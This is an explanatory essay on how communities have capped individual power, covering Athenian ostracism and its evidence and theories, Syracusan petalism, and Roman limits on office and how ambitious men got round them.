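# Historical limits on individual power: ostracism, term limits, sumptuary laws, wealth caps and antitrust

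## Why communities have limited individual power, and how to tell whether a limit worked

For about 2,500 years, communities have tried to stop individuals from becoming too powerful to be governed. Athenians voted prominent men into exile. Later lawmakers limited how long a president could serve, restricted what rich families could wear, capped how much land a household could own, taxed large fortunes and split up companies.

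These measures work in very different ways, but they respond to one problem. A person can break no rule and still become so strong, rich or admired that ordinary law no longer restrains them. Courts can do little without an offence, and by the time such a person commits one, the judges, soldiers or voters may be on their side. Communities have therefore used *power caps*, rules that set an upper limit on what one person may hold or do, whether or not that person has done wrong.

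### The tall ears of grain

The best-known ancient illustration of the idea is a story about two tyrants, which to the Greeks meant men who had taken sole power outside the established constitution. Herodotus, in *Histories*, tells how Periander, who ruled Corinth around 600 BC, sent a messenger to ask Thrasybulus of Miletus how he could govern most safely. Without answering, Thrasybulus walked the messenger through a field of grain and cut off every ear that stood taller than the rest, until he had ruined the best part of the crop. The messenger reported that Thrasybulus was mad and had destroyed his own property. Periander understood that he was being advised to kill his most eminent subjects. He had begun as a milder ruler than his father, but from then on he was a more murderous one.

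In Herodotus, a Corinthian named Socles tells the story to show the Spartans what tyranny is like and talk them out of restoring a tyrant at Athens. Aristotle, writing in the fourth century BC, reversed the roles, so that Thrasybulus asks for advice and Periander does the cutting. But he argued that people who condemn tyranny and criticize this advice are not entirely right, because oligarchies and democracies need the same policy. He counted ostracism, the Athenian vote that sent one citizen away for ten years without a charge or trial, as a measure of the same kind.

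### Aristotle's argument in *Politics* III.13

The remark comes near the end of a long discussion of who should rule. Aristotle thinks rich, well-born, free and virtuous citizens all have some claim, because each group contributes something a city needs. But none of these claims is absolute, and each would justify more than its supporters intend. If wealth gave people the right to rule, one man richer than all the rest should rule alone. If the many rule because they are stronger, they should give way to anyone stronger than they are.

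Aristotle's own standard is what people can contribute to the good of the city, and ordinary citizens do rather well by it. Each has only some virtue and good sense, but together they may judge better than a few excellent men, just as a feast that many people contribute to can be better than one that a single host pays for.

Aristotle then allows an exception for a person whose virtue and political ability so far exceed everyone else's that no comparison is possible. Treating him as an equal would do him an injustice, and law is only for equals. Anyone who tried to legislate for such a man would look ridiculous, like the hares in a fable who claimed equality for all in front of the lions. Aristotle says democracies introduced ostracism because they aim at equality above everything. They banished for a time those who had become dominant through wealth, the number of their friends or any other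 political influence.

Aristotle distinguishes between two sorts of person. He sees "a kind of political justice" in expelling a man who is merely too rich, too strong or too popular. He argues from proportion: a painter will not leave a figure with an oversized foot, however beautiful the foot, and a chorus-master will not admit a singer who is louder and better than all the others. Good governments face this problem as much as bad ones, and they may expel such men in the common interest.

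Aristotle has two reservations about ostracism. First, he thinks it would be better for the lawgiver to arrange the constitution from the start so that nobody needs it. In Book V of the Politics, he suggests keeping terms of office short, giving citizens moderate honours over a long time rather than great honours all at once, and sending a man abroad only if he has still gained too much power from friends or money. Second, he complains that cities had used ostracism for factional purposes rather than for the good of their constitutions.

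The person of surpassing virtue is a harder case. Aristotle thinks nobody would say that the city should expel such a person, and nobody could reasonably claim to rule him, any more than they could claim to rule Zeus. He concludes that the only course left is for everyone to obey such men gladly and for them to be kings for life.

Scholars have argued for over a century that this ending contradicts Aristotle's theory of justice and his picture of a city as a community of free and equal citizens who take turns in ruling, as *Monarchy and political community in Aristotle's Politics* recounts. Riesbeck, in *Aristotle on Political Community*, sees the exception as less of a threat. He reasons that people of that quality are exceedingly rare, so Aristotle strengthens the case for rule by the many by showing what it would take to defeat it. The standard does seem very high, since the great man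 must govern better than all the others combined. Apparently he must also govern better than any group that includes him, so that adding other people's judgment to his own would make the city's decisions worse.

That reading is sensible, but Aristotle gives no procedure in this chapter for recognising such a person, and an ambitious man with a large following has good reason to claim the exemption.

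### Caps, punishments and checks

A cap differs from a punishment because it needs no offender. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) defines legal punishment as something burdensome and condemnatory that an authority imposes on a supposed offender for a supposed crime. Plutarch, in *Life of Aristides*, wrote that ostracism was "not a chastisement of base practices", and an ostracized man kept the income from his property. Kirshner (2016), in *Legitimate Opposition, Ostracism, and the Law of Democracy in Ancient Athens*, argues that Athenian institutions in general made outsized influence more burdensome "whether or not one wielded clout improperly".

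Some other burdens also carry no condemnation. A parking fine does not treat the driver as a criminal, though it still follows from something the driver did. A tax is closer to a cap, since the state takes the money without blaming anyone, and a steep enough tax on large fortunes can work as a cap. Someone who defies a cap may then be punished. A president who stays on after a final term has committed an offence, but the limit already applied before the offence.

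Critics have most disliked the fact that such limits fall on people who have done nothing wrong. When some French politicians wanted to introduce ostracism in 1802, the liberal writer Benjamin Constant was appalled. He objected that nobody has the right to exile a citizen unless a regular court has convicted him under a law that names exile as the penalty (quoted in Salamanca, 2023, *Pruning of the People*). This is a serious argument against exile, which takes away a person's home, family and trade. It seems much weaker against a rule that stops a president from standing again, because nobody has a prior right to the presidency. Whether a limit is fair therefore depends a good deal on how much it takes from a blameless person.

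Checks and balances, by contrast, divide the powers of an office rather than restricting the person who holds it. A court can annul a decree and a legislature can override a veto, whoever is president. This works fairly well where power comes from office, but it does little to limit people whose influence comes from money, fame or a private following, and who may hold no office.

The problem in such cases is *conversion*, which means using one kind of advantage to gain another, such as using wealth to gain political influence. A community can try to block the conversion or limit the advantage itself. The founders of the Athenian democracy mostly tried to block conversion. According to Kirshner, they left aristocrats' property alone but reorganised the tribes through which great families had controlled citizenship, and they filled the council by lot, so that wealth and standing brought less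 political influence.

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns defends limitarianism, the view that nobody should have more than a certain upper limit of valuable goods, in particular money. One of her two main arguments in *Why Limitarianism?* (2023) rests on the assumption that no institution can keep money out of politics. If that is right, protecting political equality requires limiting how much money people have. Her critic Robert Huseby replies that the real problem is the gap between people, and that an upper limit is neither necessary nor sufficient to close it. Robeyns concedes that a limit is not sufficient, but says it narrows the gap and applies to the people who can spend vast sums on politics without reducing their own flourishing. According to *The Expressive Injustice of Being Rich*, some writers in this debate have also proposed a limit on power itself for the sake of political equality.

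### What a cap consists of, and how people get around it

Any cap has four features: what it measures, its *trigger* (the fact or decision that brings it into force against someone), who decides, and what happens to the person.

Ostracism measured political weight only loosely, through the opinion of the voters. Citizens voted, and the man they named went abroad for ten years, then returned with his rights intact. A presidential term limit is based on time in office or the number of terms. It takes effect on a set date without anyone's decision, unless there is a dispute, and the former president keeps money, friends and reputation.

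Limits imposed by vote and limits set by a fixed date have opposite weaknesses. Voters can act against a kind of power that no lawmaker foresaw, but they can also act out of envy or for a faction, as Aristotle complained. A fixed date is much harder to abuse, but it applies regardless of the circumstances.

People who want to escape a cap have five main routes:

- *Substitution*: moving to a form of power that the cap does not measure, as when a landowner at the legal limit starts lending money.
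- *Proxy*: having a relative, ally or company hold the power on one's behalf.
- *Reset*: restarting the count, for instance through a new constitution under which earlier terms no longer matter.
- *Exit*: moving oneself or one's assets beyond the reach of the rule.
- *Capture*: gaining control of those who write, interpret or enforce the cap.

The design of a cap largely determines which forms of evasion are tempting. If the cap measures power narrowly, people can switch to a kind of power it doesn't measure or act through proxies. If it depends on a count, such as terms served, they can try to restart the count. If a few officials or judges decide how it applies, a powerful person has only those few to win over. Leaving is easiest for people whose power comes from money, which is generally easier to move than land or office.

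It also matters whom a cap protects. Democrats at Athens used ostracism to defend the many against a few eminent men, while the tyrant Periander cut down eminent men to defend himself. Ruling groups have often used caps to keep newcomers from rising to their level, as with dress laws that reserved certain fabrics for the nobility. Aristotle saw that every kind of regime has a use for levelling. A cap can therefore do exactly what its makers wanted without making the community any freer.

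### Four tests

Whether a limit worked depends on whether it bound the people it targeted, whether it prevented the harm its makers feared, how long it lasted, and what drawbacks it had. A limit can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. For example, a land ceiling might bind every large owner in a country and still prevent nothing, if the same families keep running the country through banks or ministries.

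It is usually easiest to establish whether a limit constrained anyone, because exiles, elections, landholdings and court orders leave records. Showing that a limit prevented tyranny is much harder. If a city had a limit and no tyrant, the limit may have stopped one, but it may also be that nobody tried to become one, or that something else, such as a loyal army, prevented it.

Athenians seldom used ostracism, and there are at least two reasonable explanations. The threat alone may have kept ambitious men in check. Or the institution may have been largely symbolic, a reminder to the elite of who was in charge, as the classicist Sara Forsdyke argues. She adds that expelling one man could hardly have saved the regime from a substantial threat. Kirshner, who thinks ostracism did restrain dangerous influence, replies that both points are deductions about what must have been the case, and are too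 weak to support her conclusion. That seems fair, but the same objection applies to inferring from the years without an ostracism that the threat worked.

More data would not necessarily settle such questions. The United States has long and detailed homicide statistics, yet the National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) found existing studies uninformative about whether capital punishment affects the homicide rate. One reason was that the studies lacked a credible model of how potential murderers perceive the risk of execution. In research on deterrence between countries, large statistical comparisons cannot escape selection bias, and close studies of a few cases do not generalise, according to *Dancing in the Dark* (2023), a review by the Dutch strategic studies institute HCSS.

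Selection bias makes it especially hard to judge whether limits on power work. Communities tend to adopt them when they already fear someone, so places with limits may look more dangerous than places without. A ruler strong enough to abolish a limit was probably strong already, so the tyranny that follows does not prove that the limit had been holding him back. The most useful evidence comes from leaders who tried to exceed a limit and failed, with a record of what stopped them, or from similar communities of which only some had the limit. Such cases can make it seem more or less likely that a limit prevented tyranny, but they seldom prove it.

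How long a limit lasted is easy to measure, but doesn't by itself show that the limit worked. A limit may survive for centuries because it is effective or because it barely inconveniences powerful people.

The harm from limiting someone's power falls partly on that person and partly on everyone else. Periander's messenger saw only a man destroying his own best grain, but the waste he noticed has a parallel in politics. Influential people are often unusually able, and a community that removes them loses what they could do. The Athenians had some protection against this loss because they could recall an exile early when a greater danger appeared. Kirshner lists Aristides and Kimon among the men they recalled.

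## Ostracism in Athens, 508 to 415 BC

Ostracism came out of a power struggle in which rivals usually exiled one another. Pisistratus made himself tyrant of Athens for the third and last time in 546 BC, and his son Hippias held on until 510. Two aristocrats, Isagoras and Cleisthenes, then fought for control of the city. Cleisthenes won over the common people, Isagoras called in the Spartans, and Cleisthenes had to flee along with seven hundred families (Tridimas 2016, *Conflict, democracy and voter choice*). The Athenians rose against the occupiers and brought the exiles home. Cleisthenes then reshaped the constitution, and later Athenians also credited him with the law on ostracism. The law let the people exile one man at a time without punishing his family.

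### The procedure

The Athenians divided their official year into ten periods called prytanies. In the sixth, around January, the Assembly voted by show of hands on whether to hold an ostracism that year. Nobody named candidates or gave speeches. If a majority voted yes, the Athenians voted on whom to expel in the eighth prytany, about two months later. Salamanca notes that both votes coincided with city festivals, at a time when farms needed less work, so that country people could attend. The delay between the votes gave people time to calm down and to campaign.

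On the day of the vote, officials fenced off part of the agora, the main square, leaving ten entrances, one for each tribe. Each citizen brought a potsherd, an *ostrakon*, with a name of his choice scratched or painted on it, and handed it in with the writing face down. Officials checked that he had the right to vote and handed in only one sherd, according to the University of Giessen's *The Ostraca of the Kerameikos Excavation in Athens*.

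The man named on the most sherds had ten days to settle his affairs before leaving Athens for ten years. He kept his citizenship and income, and could return early only if the Assembly decreed it. In 481/480 the Athenians restricted where exiles could live, using the capes of Geraestus on Euboea and Scyllaeum in the Peloponnese as limits. Anyone who broke this rule permanently lost his civic rights. Translators disagree about whether exiles had to live between the capes, which would have kept them away from Persian territory, or no nearer to Athens than the capes, which would have kept them away from Athenian politics.

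### Six thousand sherds

Ancient writers also disagree about what the figure of 6,000 referred to. Plutarch says that magistrates first counted all the sherds and declared the vote void if there were fewer than 6,000. Philochorus, an Athenian historian of the third century BC, says that a man had to receive at least 6,000 to be ostracized. Both passages are in the translations collected at California State University, Northridge.

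Suppose 8,000 citizens vote, with 3,000 naming one politician, 2,500 naming a second and the rest scattering their votes. Under Plutarch's rule the first man leaves Athens, although five voters in eight did not choose him. Under Philochorus's rule nobody leaves, because exile requires 6,000 votes against one man, three-quarters of this turnout. If exactly 6,000 citizens voted, Plutarch's rule could exile someone on 2,000 votes or fewer, while Philochorus's would require all 6,000 to name the same man.

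Plutarch's version, in which 6,000 was a quorum, is much easier to believe. Six thousand was about a fifth of the citizens, and Tridimas cites an estimate that perhaps 3,000 attended an ordinary Assembly in the fifth century. Finds from the Agora also support Plutarch. James Sickinger, of Florida State University, could assign 198 of 277 newly excavated sherds to a name, and 95 of those 198, just under half, name Xanthippus, the father of Pericles. A man with that share would have received 6,000 votes only if about 12,500 citizens had voted. The estimate is rough, since the sherds come from more than one vote and survived by chance. But the Athenians also required 6,000 voters for some other decisions, such as grants of citizenship, and most modern accounts treat the figure as a quorum.

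Because an ostracism required a quorum of 6,000 voters, a threatened man's supporters could protect him by staying at home. If 6,800 citizens planned to vote and 900 of them stayed away to protect him, the remaining 5,900 could not ostracise him.

### The men they sent away

Ten ostracisms are reasonably certain, on the list that Tridimas takes from Forsdyke. The dates are approximate.

| Date BC | Man ostracised | What writers connect with the vote | Early recall |
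|---|---|---|---|
| 487 | Hipparchus son of Charmus | Kinship with Pisistratus | General recall, 481/480 |
| 486 | Megacles son of Hippocrates | Friendship with the tyrants | General recall |
| 485 | Name lost | Friendship with the tyrants | General recall |
| 484 | Xanthippus son of Ariphron | Too much power | General recall |
| 482 | Aristides son of Lysimachus | Opposition to Themistocles | General recall |
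| 471 | Megacles, a second time | Showy wealth | None recorded |
| 470 | Themistocles son of Neocles | Arrogance and eminence | None |
| 461 | Cimon son of Miltiades | Friendship with Sparta | Yes, within about five years |
| 442 | Thucydides son of Melesias | Opposition to Pericles | None recorded |
| 416 or 415 | Hyperbolus son of Antiphanes | Bad character, or a pact between his rivals | None recorded |

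If Cleisthenes wrote the law, the Athenians had it for twenty years before they used it. The *Athenian Constitution*, attributed to Aristotle but probably written by one of his followers, attributes the delay to the leniency of the democracy, which had let the tyrants' friends stay if they had committed no crimes. The Athenians first used the law two years after they beat the Persians at Marathon, when they had gained confidence. Some scholars suspect instead that the Athenians passed the law only just before the first vote, which is how they read a fragment of Androtion, a fourth-century historian.

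For the first three years that they used ostracism, the Athenians removed friends of the fallen tyrants. In the fourth year they began to remove anyone who seemed too powerful, starting with Xanthippus.

The case of Aristides is the best argument that Athens gained from ostracism. In 483 the state made a hundred talents from its silver mines, and some citizens wanted to share the money out. Themistocles persuaded the people to lend a talent to each of the hundred richest Athenians instead, and each built a warship. Aristides opposed the fleet, and the Athenians ostracized him. Two years later those ships fought the Persians at Salamis. The historian Martin Ostwald, whom Tridimas quotes, thinks the naval policy could not have survived steady opposition from someone as influential as Aristides. The timing is consistent with his view, but nobody can verify it.

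Plutarch's story about the same vote is less flattering to the voters. An illiterate man who did not recognise Aristides asked him to write "Aristides" on his sherd, because he was tired of hearing Aristides called "the Just", and Aristides did so. Cartledge, in *Ostracism*, thinks the anecdote is probably false.

When Xerxes marched on Greece, the Athenians recalled everyone they had ostracised, and both Xanthippus and Aristides served in the war. According to Plutarch (Perseids translation), the Athenians issued the recall mainly because they feared Aristides would join the enemy.

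The Athenians later ostracised Themistocles too. He settled in Argos and travelled around the Peloponnese until the Spartans accused him of plotting with Persia. Athens sent men to arrest him, but he escaped and eventually died in the Persian empire. Exile had removed him from the Assembly, but it also put him out of reach when the Athenians wanted to try him.

The Spartans asked Athens for military help, then sent the Athenian troops home as suspected conspirators. The insulted Athenians ostracized Cimon (or Kimon), a rich general and Sparta's best-known friend in the city. After a defeat at Tanagra, around 457, they wanted him back, and his rival Pericles proposed the decree to recall him.

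Thucydides son of Melesias (not the historian) took over Cimon's following. He was ostracized after a quarrel with Pericles over a building programme that critics said Pericles was funding with the allies' money. Pericles then served as general for fifteen years in a row without a serious challenger. This case fits poorly with the view that ostracism limited the strongest man. Smithsonian Magazine mentions sherds with Pericles' name on them, but the vote removed his chief opponent. Ostracism exiled the man with the most determined enemies, and a leader with a secure majority may have been the least likely to be exiled.

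### What the voters wrote

Archaeologists have recovered more than 10,500 of these ballots. About 9,000 come from the Kerameikos, the potters' quarter and cemetery, where most of them lay in a filled-in channel of the river Eridanos. Many fit together as pieces of the same pots, which is one reason the University of Giessen project assigns most of them to a single vote, the one that exiled Megacles in 471. Matching pieces from that vote carry the names of Aristides, Themistocles, Megacles and Cimon, so people who broke up a pot together did not always vote against the same man. Brenne (2018) published the find in *Die Ostraka vom Kerameikos*, which also lists votes before 471 and two possible later ones, in 443 and 416.

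Mabel Lang catalogued another 1,145 sherds from the Agora, according to Zero Books Online's *Athenian Agora XXV*. A later find of more than 150 sherds, naming only five candidates, probably dates from or near the year Xanthippus was exiled (Sickinger 2017, *New Ostraka from the Athenian Agora*).

Most voters wrote only a man's name and his father's name or home district on the sherd. Others added a reason. One called Callixenus a traitor. Several called Callias son of Cratius, whom no surviving author mentions, a Mede, meaning a friend of Persia. Voters attacked Megacles over his horses and his adultery, and one told Cimon to take his sister Elpinice and go. *L’ostracismo di Santippo, figlio di Arrifrone* discusses a verse couplet that called Xanthippus the guiltiest of the city's accursed leaders. At least seven people voted to banish Hunger. Six of those sherds date from the late 470s and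 one from the 480s, so even if the votes were jokes, they did not all come from a single group.

Peter Siewert classified the remarks that some voters wrote on their ostraca. Political accusations form the largest group, as Salamanca reports, but they concern treason and Persian sympathies more than tyranny, and many other remarks are about sex, greed or arrogance. The voters' reasons were more mixed than the respectable political causes that later historians gave for each ostracism, although the people who wrote insults may not have been typical.

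One group of sherds seems never to have been used in a vote. In 1937 Oscar Broneer found about 190 pieces, nearly all against Themistocles, in a well on the north slope of the Acropolis. Most are the bases of drinking cups, according to Dickinson College Commentaries. Scholars can tell from the handwriting that only about fourteen people wrote them. The excavation record in ASCSA's *Ostrakon of Themistokles Neokleos* assigns one cup base to "hand A".

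Damen (2022), in *History and Civilization*, attributes the store to a faction that prepared more ballots than it could hand out and threw the rest away. The ballots could also have come from a service for people who could not write well. Joining sherds from elsewhere, some with the same handwriting, are good evidence for that kind of help, and Brewminate's *Ostracism* interprets them as neighbours writing for each other. But a neutral scribe would presumably have stocked several names. Almost all the ballots in this store name Themistocles, which looks like campaigning, unless someone had sorted the leftovers by name before dumping them. Either way, the scale is modest, since each writer produced about fourteen pieces on average and the whole store equals 3 per cent of a quorum.

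### Hyperbolus

The last ostracism has the worst reputation. Athens was formally at peace with Sparta, which Nicias wanted to preserve and Alcibiades to end. The people agreed to hold an ostracism, which seemed certain to remove one of them. According to Plutarch, the two men then combined their followers to ostracize Hyperbolus instead, a lesser politician who had not expected to be a target.

Invented figures show how such a pact would work. Say that 6,000 citizens vote. Nicias's side casts 2,600 sherds against Alcibiades, Alcibiades' side casts 2,400 against Nicias, and 1,000 people write other names. Alcibiades goes. If both sides write "Hyperbolus" instead, he receives 5,000 and both leaders stay. (On Philochorus's reading of the rule, 5,000 would not be enough, and nobody would leave.)

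Forsdyke doubts that leaders could have steered so many voters, but they did not need to steer them all. With these figures, if only 35 per cent of each side obeyed, Hyperbolus would still come first with 1,750 sherds, against 1,690 for Alcibiades and 1,560 for Nicias. When the person with the most sherds is ostracised, a fairly small disciplined group can change the outcome. This comes close to capture, since the two men threatened by the vote would have controlled its result.

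It is unclear whether they did so. Thucydides, a historian alive at the time, says that the Athenians ostracised Hyperbolus for his wickedness and the shame he brought on the city, and he mentions no pact. Plutarch, writing about five hundred years later, knew two versions of the story, one of which replaces Nicias with a man named Phaeax. David Rosenbloom, in Tridimas's summary, thinks that Hyperbolus, whose money came from manufacturing, called for the vote himself, hoping that survival would prove him fit to lead, and that the voters preferred the old landed families. A pact was feasible, but Hyperbolus's unpopularity would explain the result just as well.

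### Rival explanations

The oldest explanation, that ostracism kept out tyrants, has a practical weakness. Athens already had laws that punished attempted tyranny with death or outlawry, and a man planning a coup could ignore a vote held once a year with two months' notice. W. Robert Connor, quoted by Salamanca, offers the best defence of the old view. He argues that Athenian politics depended on personal ties, so a faction would break up without its leader. That may be true of some factions, but Cimon's survived his exile and found a new leader in Thucydides.

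Forsdyke sees ostracism as largely symbolic and interprets it in light of earlier exiles. Aristocratic factions had exiled each other in large numbers and indefinitely, and the losers came back with foreign armies. In her account, by taking over the power to exile and using it sparingly, the people also removed the reason for revenge. The contrast between exiling seven hundred families and exiling one man helps explain the mild terms. Her account fits the 480s better than the later cases. By 442 nobody had seen a mass expulsion for two generations, and the people were hardly united against the elite, since many of them must have supported Thucydides.

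Ostwald and Cartledge think ostracism settled deadlocks over policy, and their strongest example is the dispute over the fleet. But the Assembly could decide policy directly, and the sherds name more than 130 men, which does not look like a choice between two programmes.

Tridimas approaches the question as an economist and asks why an ambitious aristocrat would create a device that might exile him. Let *Y* be a leader's private income and *R* the gain from holding power. In a violent contest he wins with probability *P*, fighting destroys a share *d* of everything, and his own war costs take a share *g* of his income. If he loses, he loses his property too. His expected payoff is

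*P*(1 − *d*)(*Y* + *R*) − *gY*.

In peaceful politics he wins the Assembly with probability *Q* and escapes ostracism with probability *F*. Campaigning costs him a share *x* of his income, and ostracism, if it comes, a share *w*. The payoff becomes

*FQR* + [1 − *w*(1 − *F*) − *x*]*Y*.

Suppose *Y* and *R* are both 100 and he has even odds in either contest. Fighting destroys a fifth of everything and costs him another fifth of his income, while campaigning and ostracism each cost a tenth of his income. If his risk of ostracism is one in ten, violence is worth 60 to him and peaceful politics is worth 134. Even if the risk is one in two, peaceful politics is worth 110. The difference is large because the loser in peaceful politics keeps nearly all his property, which may be why powerful men accepted ostracism.

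The second half of Tridimas's model explains why ostracism was rare. The people who attended in January could not be sure what a larger crowd would do in March. In a simple example, leaders and voters have positions on a scale from 0 to 1, and a voter's dissatisfaction is the square of his distance from whoever leads. Leader A is at 0.2, leader B is at 0.8, and the voter who tips the January decision is at 0.3. While both leaders remain and win equally often, the result is roughly a leader at 0.5, which gives this voter a dissatisfaction of 0.04. That falls to 0.01 if B is ostracised but rises to 0.25 if A is. He should therefore call for an ostracism only if he is at least 87.5 per cent sure that the crowd will choose B.

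This model explains the Athenians' restraint without assuming they were especially virtuous. But much of the result depends on the assumption that two rivals together produce a moderate compromise. If they produce paralysis or street fighting instead, keeping both does far more harm. The model also does little to explain why five of the ten cases fall within six years.

The variety of the insults led Matteo Barbato, whom Salamanca cites, to an explanation based on honour. He distinguishes the respect that citizens owed one another as equals from the special respect that a man earned by great deeds. An Athenian could offend by demanding too much special respect, as Themistocles did when he kept reminding people of his services, or could forfeit the respect owed to an equal through treason or disgraceful conduct. One sherd condemns Themistocles "on account of honour". On this view, Hyperbolus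 is no longer an exception, because shame was always a possible ground for ostracism. But almost any complaint about a politician can count as a matter of honour, so it is hard to imagine a sherd that would contradict the theory.

Salamanca herself emphasizes the exile's return, arguing that ten years away would teach a proud man to respect the people and that the city expected to take him back. She compares ostracism to the temporary exile of oath-breaking gods in the poet Hesiod and of some killers in Plato's *Laws*, and she argues that Aristides cooperated more openly with his old rival after his return. The terms of exile do suggest that the Athenians wanted their politicians back, but there is little evidence that exile reformed them. Hesiod and Plato were writing about offenders. An invasion cut short the exiles of the 480s, and Athens brought Cimon home for military reasons. Themistocles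 went over to Persia, and conspirators murdered Hyperbolus on Samos in 411.

Ostracism may not have had a single purpose. Voters named a person without having to give a reason, so thousands of people could use the same vote for different ends. Of the effects that scholars propose, the end of mass exile has the strongest support, because the change is visible in the historical record. Ostracism may also have helped Athens gain a fleet. There is much less evidence that it stopped anyone from becoming a tyrant.

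### Why it lapsed

The Athenians never repealed the law on ostracism. The Assembly probably continued to vote each year on whether to hold an ostracism until late in the fourth century, but it seems to have voted no every time after Hyperbolus was ostracized. Plutarch says that people felt ostracism had been misused and gave it up in disgust.

Tridimas suggests a different cause. In the fourth century the city paid the first 6,000 citizens who attended the Assembly, so the January voters came to resemble the March voters and could predict whom they would exile. He argues that they then saw no benefit in exiling anybody. That is possible, but his model can also imply the opposite. The voter at 0.3 in the example above hesitated only because he was unsure of the result, and he would have voted yes if he had been certain that B would be exiled.

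The courts are a more convincing explanation. Fourth-century politicians attacked each other through *eisangelia*, an impeachment for treason, corruption or subversion, and through the *graphe paranomon*, a prosecution over an unlawful decree, in which the court could annul the decree and punish its proposer. A prosecutor chose his target, so he did not risk the vote falling on a third man or on himself. He also did not have to wait for winter or find 6,000 voters. Rosenbloom adds that the newer commercial rich preferred to fight in court. Forsdyke doubts that anyone meant prosecutions to replace ostracism, but no plan was needed if the newer method let politicians target a rival more reliably.

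The change largely replaced a mild limit on individual power with harsh punishments, which could include death. A defendant could answer the charge, which a candidate for ostracism never could, but the prosecutor had to allege an offence, real or invented.

Oligarchs overthrew the democracy twice soon after the last ostracism. The first takeover came in 411, during a disastrous war, and the second in 404, just after the war ended and with Spartan backing. Exiling one man would probably not have prevented either.

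### Petalism at Syracuse

Other Greek cities held similar votes, among them Argos, Megara and Miletus. Syracuse, in Sicily, adopted its version around 454 BC, after Tyndarides had gathered a bodyguard from the poor and tried to make himself tyrant. The Syracusans executed him and then passed a law under which each voter wrote the name of the citizen he considered most powerful on an olive leaf (*petalon*). The man named on the most leaves went into exile for five years.

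Diodorus, a Sicilian historian of the first century BC, says that as the leading men of Syracuse left one after another, the most respectable of the rest withdrew from politics to look after their estates and lived in luxury. Demagogues and malicious prosecutors took their place, civil conflict grew worse, and the Syracusans repealed the law.

If Diodorus's account is accurate, it is the clearest ancient evidence that a cap can deprive a city of more talent than it formally removes, because able people stay out of politics to avoid being noticed. But Barbato's *Political Conflict in Diodorus Siculus* gives good reason for caution. Diodorus tells eleven stories of political conflict, set in different cities and periods, that all feature the "most respectable" citizens, and he uses them to teach moral lessons. The decline into luxury is another theme he often returns to. He probably took the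 outline from an earlier Sicilian historian, Timaeus, so the law and its repeal are likely historical, but the explanation for the repeal may be his own.

There was no comparable retreat in Athens. Ambitious men kept competing for influence through seventy years of ostracism, even though exile lasted twice as long as it did at Syracuse. The difference may be due to how often each city exiled people. The Athenians are known to have ostracized someone in about one year in seven, whereas Diodorus describes a steady loss of leading men at Syracuse but gives no number.

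## Limits on office and landholding in Rome, Venice and Florence

The Athenians could ostracize anyone, and they decided each time whom to ostracize. The Romans, and later the Venetians and Florentines, mostly set their limits in advance for anyone who held a certain office or a certain amount of land, so an ambitious man could study the rules for years.

### Roman office

After the Romans drove out their last king, traditionally in 509 BC, they came to divide his powers between two magistrates who served for one year, the consuls. Each consul could block the other's actions, and anyone could prosecute him once his year was over. In an emergency, a consul could appoint a dictator, who commanded alone for at most six months.

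These rules did not stop a popular general from winning election repeatedly. In 342 BC, by tradition, Lucius Genucius, a tribune elected by the plebeians (the citizens outside the old nobility), carried a measure that made a man wait ten years before holding the same office again and forbade him to hold two offices in one year. In the CHLT translation, Livy, who wrote three centuries later, lists the measure among things he found in various authorities and wonders whether the Romans really made all these concessions.

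If the law requiring ten years between consulships existed, the Romans soon made exceptions to it. Publilius Philo was consul in 327, 320 and 315 BC. When voters wanted to re-elect the general Quintus Fabius, he had the law read aloud to stop them. Livy writes in *Ab urbe condita* that the tribunes offered to exempt him, and that Fabius asked what use it was to make laws if their makers broke them. The voters still elected him for 297, and again for 295.

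The censor Appius Claudius tried to get round a different limit. Censors registered citizens and their property, and a law limited them to eighteen months in office. In an early attempt to reset a term limit, Appius argued that the law had bound only the censors in office when it passed, because the people had chosen all later ones by a newer decision. Livy comments, in the Perseids translation, that the quibble convinced no one, but three tribunes protected Appius and he stayed in office.

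In 180 BC the tribune Lucius Villius added minimum ages for office. Scholars think they were 36 for an aedile, who looked after the city and its games, 39 for a praetor, who judged cases or commanded armies, and 42 for a consul, according to Corvinus' *Lex Villia Annalis* (2018). By then the Romans usually elected six praetors a year but only two consuls, so at most a third of former praetors could become consul, and every repeated consulship took a place from someone else. Around 151 BC, after Marcus Claudius Marcellus had become consul for a third time, the Romans banned second consulships, so the twenty consulships in a decade would go to twenty different men.

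Hans Beck, in a chapter of Pina Polo's *Cursus Honorum* (2025), thinks later Romans made Villius's law sound more important than it was. The urgent problem of the 180s was money. Acilius Glabrio, for instance, became the favourite for the censorship in 189 by handing out lavish gifts, but withdrew when his rivals threatened him with charges over war booty. Two years later the Senate capped spending on one general's victory games at 80,000 sesterces, whoever paid for them. Beck finds it hard to see how a minimum age would have helped with this. But the law did address another worry, that a young man with one great victory might overtake everybody else, as Scipio Africanus had when he became consul at about thirty.

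### How the Roman rules gave way

The first weak point was *prorogation*, the extension of a general's command after his year in office had ended. In 327 BC Publilius Philo was besieging Naples when his consulship ran out, and the Romans let him continue "in place of a consul". This was sensible, since a siege could outlast a consul's year in office. But from then on a man could command an army for years, while the limits on office applied only to his years as a magistrate.

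The exceptions became much larger after 107 BC, when Gaius Marius won his first consulship. Two migrating peoples, the Cimbri and Teutones, destroyed a Roman army in 105, and frightened voters then elected Marius consul every year from 104 to 100. He took a seventh consulship in 86, during a civil war.

That war had begun in 88, when an assembly took an eastern command from the consul Sulla and gave it to Marius. Sulla marched his army on Rome. After winning in 82, he became dictator with no time limit and restored the old rules on the order of offices, minimum ages and the ten-year gap between consulships. He served as consul in 80, eight years after his first term. In 70, about eleven years after Sulla's law, Pompey became consul at 35 without holding any of the lower offices first.

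Julius Caesar was at first more careful to keep the required gap between consulships, serving in 59 BC and next in 48. In between, he governed Gaul for almost ten years because his allies renewed his five-year command. When the Senate ordered him to give up his army, he led it into Italy. He became dictator for ten years in 46 and for life early in 44. A group of senators murdered him that March. A year later Cicero, a defender of the Republic, urged the Senate to waive the age rules for Caesar's heir Octavian, who was not yet twenty and later became the emperor Augustus.

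The war against Hannibal is good evidence that emergency exceptions did not destroy the Republic. In 217, after a terrible defeat, the Romans allowed former consuls to stand again as often as the people liked, for as long as the war stayed in Italy. They returned to the normal rules before the war was over. Beck finds that only three men held repeat consulships between 207 and 180, and all three had waited at least ten years. Some Romans had also held very long commands. Scipio Africanus led armies in Spain and Africa for most of the years from 210 to 201, then came home and gave up his command.

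The later cases do not fit the claim very well either. Marius had the most flagrant run of consulships, but he returned to private life when it ended in 100 BC. Sulla, the first to march on Rome, was serving an ordinary one-year consulship at the time. A long command clearly mattered only for Caesar, because it gave him money and an army that had served under him for years.

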